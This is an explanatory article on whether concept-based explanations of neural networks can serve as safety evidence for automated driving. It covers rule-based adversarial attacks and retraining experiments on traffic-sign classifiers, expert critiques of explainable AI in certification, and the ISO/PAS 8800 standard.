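The set of failing outputs can therefore be no larger than that of the ordinary attack, which is the special case with no conditions. Adding a condition can remove outputs from the set but never add any. For example, three yes-or-no answers (red, octagonal, stop sign) have eight possible combinations. An ordinary attack succeeds with any of the four that lack the stop sign, but only the one that has both red and octagonal breaks the rule.

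The proof is about outputs and does not show that the search is faster, since failing images may be rarer and harder to find. Dankworth and Schwalbe expect the search to shrink in practice too, and hope that the few violations it finds will be especially informative for retraining. The program needs little that is new, because existing attack methods can lower the rule's fuzzy truth value step by step.

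Other rules expose faults that an ordinary attack would not reveal. The rule "not octagonal implies not stop sign" fails when the network still reports a stop sign although the concept model no longer finds an octagon. The network may then be relying on something other than the shape, but a test of outputs would not detect this because the output is correct and may be highly confident.

In a safety case, one such image can refute the claim that a network obeys the rule for all small changes to a given picture, but only if the concept models are right about the image. Dankworth and Schwalbe warn that concept models are noisy and probably easier to fool than the network's logic. If the attack has fooled them, it has exposed an error in the concept models rather than in the network. Failing to find such an image is much weaker evidence for the claim than finding one is against it, because the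 search covers only the pictures, rules and sizes of change that somebody chose to try, and a better attack might have succeeded. Ruling out violations altogether would take a formal proof. The position paper sketches how the flat boundary of a linear concept model could make such proofs easier, but does not carry one out. Easier proofs would be a step towards the guarantees Schwalbe had asked for in Kiel.

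### Repairing the network

A year later, Dankworth and Schwalbe tested the idea with Felix Mächtle and Thomas Eisenbarth of Lübeck's institute for IT security. Their 2026 study, also called *Attack logics, not outputs*, used handwritten digits and German traffic signs. To train the concept models for the signs, they generated 7,227 pictures that combine shapes, colours and symbols at random, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. The random combinations prevent a concept model from learning to recognise "octagonal" by the word "STOP".

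On the traffic signs, the small network LeNet-5 passed 94% of the rule checks on ordinary images but 21% on attacked ones. VGG-16, a larger network, still passed 88% on attacked images.

The researchers then retrained each network on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images. They made the attacked images for one version with PGD, a standard attack on the output, and for another with the attack on the rules. They also planted a shortcut in a second set of traffic signs. Every picture had a small coloured rectangle at its left edge, with a different colour for each kind of sign, so a network could learn to classify the pictures by the colour instead of the sign. The table shows the F1 scores of the networks trained on that second set, averaged over five runs. "Attacked" refers to images made with PGD.

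| Network | Original images, before retraining | Original, after standard attack | Original, after rule attack | Attacked, after standard attack | Attacked, after rule attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.794 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.659 | 0.645 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.676 |
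| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.937 |

The rectangles had misled four of the five networks, and retraining restored most of the lost performance. Very little of this improvement came from the rules. Retraining with the standard attack raised the vision transformer's score from 0.132 to 0.926, and the rule attack added 0.013, the only gain from the rules that exceeded the variation between runs. In a control experiment that retrained networks on images altered to satisfy the rules better, the transformer still reached 0.925. The study has no comparison with networks trained further on unaltered images alone, so it is unclear how much the attacks themselves contributed.

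Retraining on rule violations also made the networks more robust. Before retraining, no network in the table scored above 0.14 on the attacked images, and afterwards all of them scored at least 0.64. Retraining on the standard attack produced higher scores for every network, which is unsurprising because those networks had trained on attacks of the same kind. The difference was largest for the transformer, which scored 0.676 on attacked images after retraining on rule violations and 0.885 after retraining on the standard attack, though the rule violations gave it a small advantage on the original images. The researchers also appear to have made the attacked images against the original networks, and a fresh attack on each retrained network would be a harder test.

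Results on the other data were similar. On traffic signs without the rectangles, the two kinds of retraining differed by at most 0.02 on original images, and the standard attack again gave equal or better robustness. On the digits, some of VGG-16's runs with the rule attack failed to converge, which lowered its average to 0.913, compared with 0.986 with the standard attack. For a small language model used to find security flaws in program code, retraining on rule violations raised the F1 score from 0.569 to 0.587, a gain within the variation between runs, while retraining on ordinary attacks lowered it to 0.423.

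Retraining also damaged the concept models that had found the violations. Dankworth and Schwalbe had warned of this in 2025, because a concept model is fitted to the inner layers of one network, and retraining changes those layers. They suggested freezing the early layers or retraining the concept models along with the network. In the 2026 experiments, the concept models stayed fixed. For VGG-16 on the ordinary traffic signs, the average F1 score of the concept models for symbols, such as the word "STOP", fell from 0.653 to 0.015 after retraining on rule violations. The network's rule compliance nevertheless rose from 0.910 to 0.956.

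Much of that compliance may be meaningless. If the concept model never finds the word "STOP", for example, the network cannot break the rule "red, octagonal and marked STOP implies stop sign". The authors therefore do not use compliance as their main measure, and they call for new ways to measure whether a network reasons correctly. Until these exist, a manufacturer that repairs a network in this way has to train and validate new concept models before it can test the rules again.

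## What do others doubt about explanations as safety evidence?

Schwalbe and her co-authors have themselves found many of the weaknesses of concept models. Outside critics raise broader doubts, mostly about explainable AI in general. Some mention concept analysis only as a promising newer variety, and no published critique seems to address Schwalbe's work by name. Their doubts are still relevant to her position because most of her tests are post-hoc, meaning that an assessor applies them to a network after training.

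### Can a certifier rely on an explanation?

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts on AI certification and explainable AI. All came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, so the answers show a range of informed opinion but not how common each view is.

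The experts had used explanations successfully during development to find errors in models, check whether a model's behaviour was plausible and understand data better. They also reported that some methods gave different results when repeated, and that two methods could explain the same decision differently. They often used SHAP, which ranks input features by their contribution to an output. They doubted its reliability but found it easy to use.

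They disagreed about certification. Some expected explanations to matter little, either because regulators can set performance thresholds instead or because explanations of complex systems cannot be robust and complete enough. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification is meant to prevent harmful defects, so it should include a method that finds defects. Even they expected explanations to be only a small part of the evidence, alongside testing, formal verification and human inspection.

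Schwalbe is close to this more favourable group. In her 2023 talk, she listed inspection alongside testing, formal checks, validation such as endurance runs, and mechanisms that catch errors while the system runs.

Nearly all the experts thought that nobody can truly measure explainability, at least without user studies. This objection is weaker against concept analysis, because a concept's IoU score doesn't measure explainability and another assessor can repeat the measurement without users. But the score has no pass mark, so a certifier still has to decide how much it should count as evidence.

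Two of the experts raised a harder problem. Certifiers now check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, and they assume that the evidence is correct. But an explanation can be wrong even if the manufacturer produced it honestly. Either the manufacturer must therefore guarantee that the explanation is correct, or the certifier must examine how the manufacturer generated it. Fresz and colleagues consider such a guarantee hardly possible at present, and the examination takes expertise in explainable AI. Schwalbe's later studies of stability and background bias give a certifier who does this specific things to check, but those checks are not sufficient.

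A certifier cannot avoid the problem by going back to tests alone because, as Schwalbe and another expert both point out, neural networks violate the assumptions behind ordinary testing.

### How much can explanations support?

Schwalbe's strongest claim is that opening the black box is "inevitable" for sufficient confidence in safety. This conflicts with a survey of explainable AI in medicine, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, in which Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) stress that a model can have other desirable properties without being explainable, and that the benefits of explainability "still need to be proven in practice". Their points don't rule out her weaker working hypothesis.

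A medical example makes it clearer how much explanations can be expected to contribute. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022) built part of a safety case for a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The network scored 0.923 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while logistic regression, the best of the simpler models, scored 0.827. They therefore chose the network and used explanations to compensate for its opacity.

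The researchers first used explanations to help choose the training data. Some patients had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours of its removal, and it was unclear whether the network should learn from them. The researchers trained one version with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient for whom only the version trained without them was right. They estimated how much each training example had helped or harmed the other version's prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from these patients, so the researchers left the whole group out.

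In validation, explanations supported the claims that the network relied on medically sensible factors and that it was robust. For the first claim, the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen supply and the ventilator's mode ranked highest, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero, as clinicians would expect. For the second, the researchers searched for changes to one patient's data that would reverse the prediction, and each of the three they found altered at least five features. This is weak evidence of robustness because a better search might find a smaller change, and Jia and colleagues say that many more patients would need checking.

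Jia and colleagues saw no role for explanations in showing that the software is built correctly and gives repeatable results, which is a task for ordinary software engineering. An explanation also cannot establish that the behaviour it describes is medically right. A clinician has to judge that, and regulators will often want clinical trials as well. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

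Schwalbe would agree, since her own template leaves performance and stability largely to other methods. But the two approaches differ on rules. Jia and colleagues prefer rankings because clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules. Agreeing on rules is easier for a pedestrian detector, since few people would dispute that heads usually belong to people. For images, Jia and colleagues think concept-based methods may be more useful than heatmaps, whose bright regions may not match anything a person would name, but they did not test this.

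### Does the explanation describe the network?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining black boxes after training when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user may not know which ones.

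Agreement on outputs isn't enough either, because the two models may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could predict the tool's outputs fairly well even if the tool never used race. She adds that anyone looking for a fault then has to troubleshoot two models. She recommends building models that people can understand in the first place, and suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

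Rudin writes about explanation in general, and mostly about tables of data, but her argument applies directly to one of Schwalbe's methods, because the rules that reproduced the face classifiers' answers are the kind of imitation she describes.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong does not apply to a concept model, because it does not imitate the network. It supports a narrower claim, for example that a layer contains information about eyes, which can be true even if most of the network remains unexplained. Rudin's point about two models still applies, since an alarm from Schwalbe's monitor can come from a fault in either the detector or the concept model.

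Rudin concedes that interpretability is harder to define for images, but holds that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021) tried this on pedestrian detection in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, with funding from the KI Absicherung project, which also supported Schwalbe. They added prototypes to CSP, an existing detector. A prototype is a point in latent space that the network learns as a typical representation of a pedestrian's centre. The detector measures how close each position in the image comes to the prototypes and reports a pedestrian where the combined similarity is high enough. An engineer can see how much each prototype contributed.

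The table shows miss rates in percent on CityPersons, a collection of street images. Each figure is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over different false-alarm rates, so lower is better. The standard set contains people more than 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden.

| Detector | Standard set | Heavily hidden people | Small people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CSP | 11.00 | 49.30 | 16.00 |
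| Simplified CSP | 14.90 | 53.85 | 21.18 |
| With one prototype | 14.72 | 52.31 | 19.82 |
| With four prototypes | 13.78 | 49.18 | 20.68 |

The simplified CSP is the fair baseline for the prototype versions because it lacks the same two refinements. (The paper's text gives the simplified CSP's miss rate on the standard set as 15.52, which does not change the ranking.) The prototypes did not reduce accuracy relative to this baseline and may have improved it slightly, as Rudin would predict. The full CSP was still clearly better on the standard set, and nobody has shown that a prototype version with the two refinements would match it.

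The gain in understanding was modest, because the many layers that turn pixels into the final representation stayed opaque and the prototypes did not correspond to anything with a name. Feifel and colleagues still had to check after training whether the prototypes in their interpretable detector worked as intended, which is the kind of post-hoc analysis Schwalbe does. Correct detections clustered around the prototypes, but some missed pedestrians and false detections lay close to them too. Feifel and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative and call for measurable tests.

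*Leveraging Interpretability* (2021), a second paper by the same researchers, called it an open question whether post-hoc methods relieve the safety concerns about trained networks. This time they built vectors for body parts into the network. Feifel's doctoral thesis, *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defended in December 2025, develops the idea further and adds metrics for what the built-in structure contributes to safety. He concludes that such a structure makes a safety argument possible. He trained the body-part detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, and reports that it adapted successfully to real scenes.

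These body parts are the same kind of concept that Schwalbe looks for in finished networks. She has also considered building concepts in during training, since in 2019 she and Schmid proposed to "identify or enforce" them. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to establish concepts during training or afterwards. Enforcing them during training gives the engineer more control, but an assessor who receives a detector from someone else can only look for them in the finished network.

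Building concepts into a network does not guarantee faithful explanations either. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), a review that Schwalbe co-wrote, describes a fault called concept leakage. A network with one unit for each concept may learn to pass other information through those units because this improves its accuracy. A unit labelled "head" could then also carry information about other things. Concept-based tools of any kind can give misleading results.

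### What about the concepts nobody listed?

Suppose an assessor tests a detector for heads, arms and legs and finds all three well represented. If the detector also relies on the shadow under a person, these tests won't show it, and the detector may fail on an overcast day. The review by Lee and colleagues lists completeness, or whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the task, as a well-known problem in the field. It also mentions the cost of labelling concepts and the lack of agreed ways to evaluate the methods.

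One reply is to let a program search the latent space for recurring patterns without a list of concepts. The review describes such methods as complete by design, but the patterns may mean nothing to a person, and somebody still has to name them. Schwalbe similarly suggested in a 2023 talk that test data should cover the features a network has learned as well as those people can name. Test images could then include a pattern the network uses even if nobody has a word for it.

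Explanations can also help to find factors missing from the list. Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023), in *AI for Safety*, used a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, as an explainable estimator outside the model under study. They checked the input features, the data and the model separately for insufficiencies and narrowed down the cause by elimination. In their case study, this revealed that fog density was relevant but missing from the inputs. The result shows that an analyst can discover an unlisted factor, but it doesn't show how many others remain.

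Even a concept on the list may be too complicated for the usual test. Schwalbe's concept models represent each concept by a single direction in latent space. Lee and colleagues consider this too simple for large networks, where a concept can spread out, overlap with others or split into separate groups. A single vector for "leg" might fit most legs but miss an unusual group, such as legs under long coats. Their review proposes regions or distributions instead, but these would lose some of the simplicity that Schwalbe's scores rely on.

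The review also finds that most research has covered still images and convolutional networks. A car may need to detect movement to tell a pedestrian from a picture of one on the side of a truck, but in 2024 hardly any research covered concepts that involve time. Vision transformers, a newer design, tie their units to positions in the image less directly than convolutional networks do, which makes it harder to locate a concept. Schwalbe's group has since included a vision transformer in its experiments with attacks on rules.

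### What does the new standard require?

When Schwalbe finished her thesis, ISO was still preparing a document on AI in road vehicles. In December 2024 it published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which complements ISO 26262. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) reports that Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that manufacturers should derive safety requirements partly from such properties. A requirement about explainability can therefore now enter a safety case through the standard.

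ISO/PAS 8800 offers less help with choosing a method. Its scope excludes the details of particular techniques such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to settle how well a detector must encode heads. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes the document's approach to opaque models as guidance on process, including monitoring throughout a system's life. ISO 21448, a related standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, is more direct. Fresz and colleagues report that it recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data, and that manufacturers can make this analysis a pass-or-fail criterion. ISO/PAS 8800 may change, as ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

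Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work at the chip maker NVIDIA, asked which explanations could meet the demands of these documents at all. They derived 19 criteria from the three ISO documents and a guide from the University of York, and grouped them by stage of development. For each criterion, a method gets 2 points if its type of output contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it does not. For a stage with n criteria, they compare methods that model cause and effect with all others:

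gap = (best causal score − best other score) / 2n

Hazard identification is scored on four criteria, for a maximum of 8. A causal model, which shows which factors cause which effects, scored 8, and the next best method scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the maximum. SHAP scored poorly because it produces a ranked list, which doesn't show cause and effect however accurate it is. Incident investigation and data management each had a gap of 50%. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that these three stages need causal explanations, while other kinds can be enough at other stages, including verification.

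They scored the methods themselves and took the standards' references to causes to require evidence of what would happen if someone intervened. They acknowledge that a looser reading would favour causal methods less. They did not score concept analysis, but by their logic a concept score would probably fail as evidence of a cause, since it does not show that the network uses the concept. It could still count as evidence in verification, where Schwalbe mainly wants to use it.

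An explanation of a suitable type can also have the wrong content. Priyadershi and colleagues disturbed the images in 1,996 driving clips in seven ways, for example with fog, rain or darkness. Their causal model linked only three of the disturbances to changes in the car's planned path, although a plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips found effects for all seven. When they tried to infer the cause of an error from the driving model's later signals, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always guessing the most common cause.
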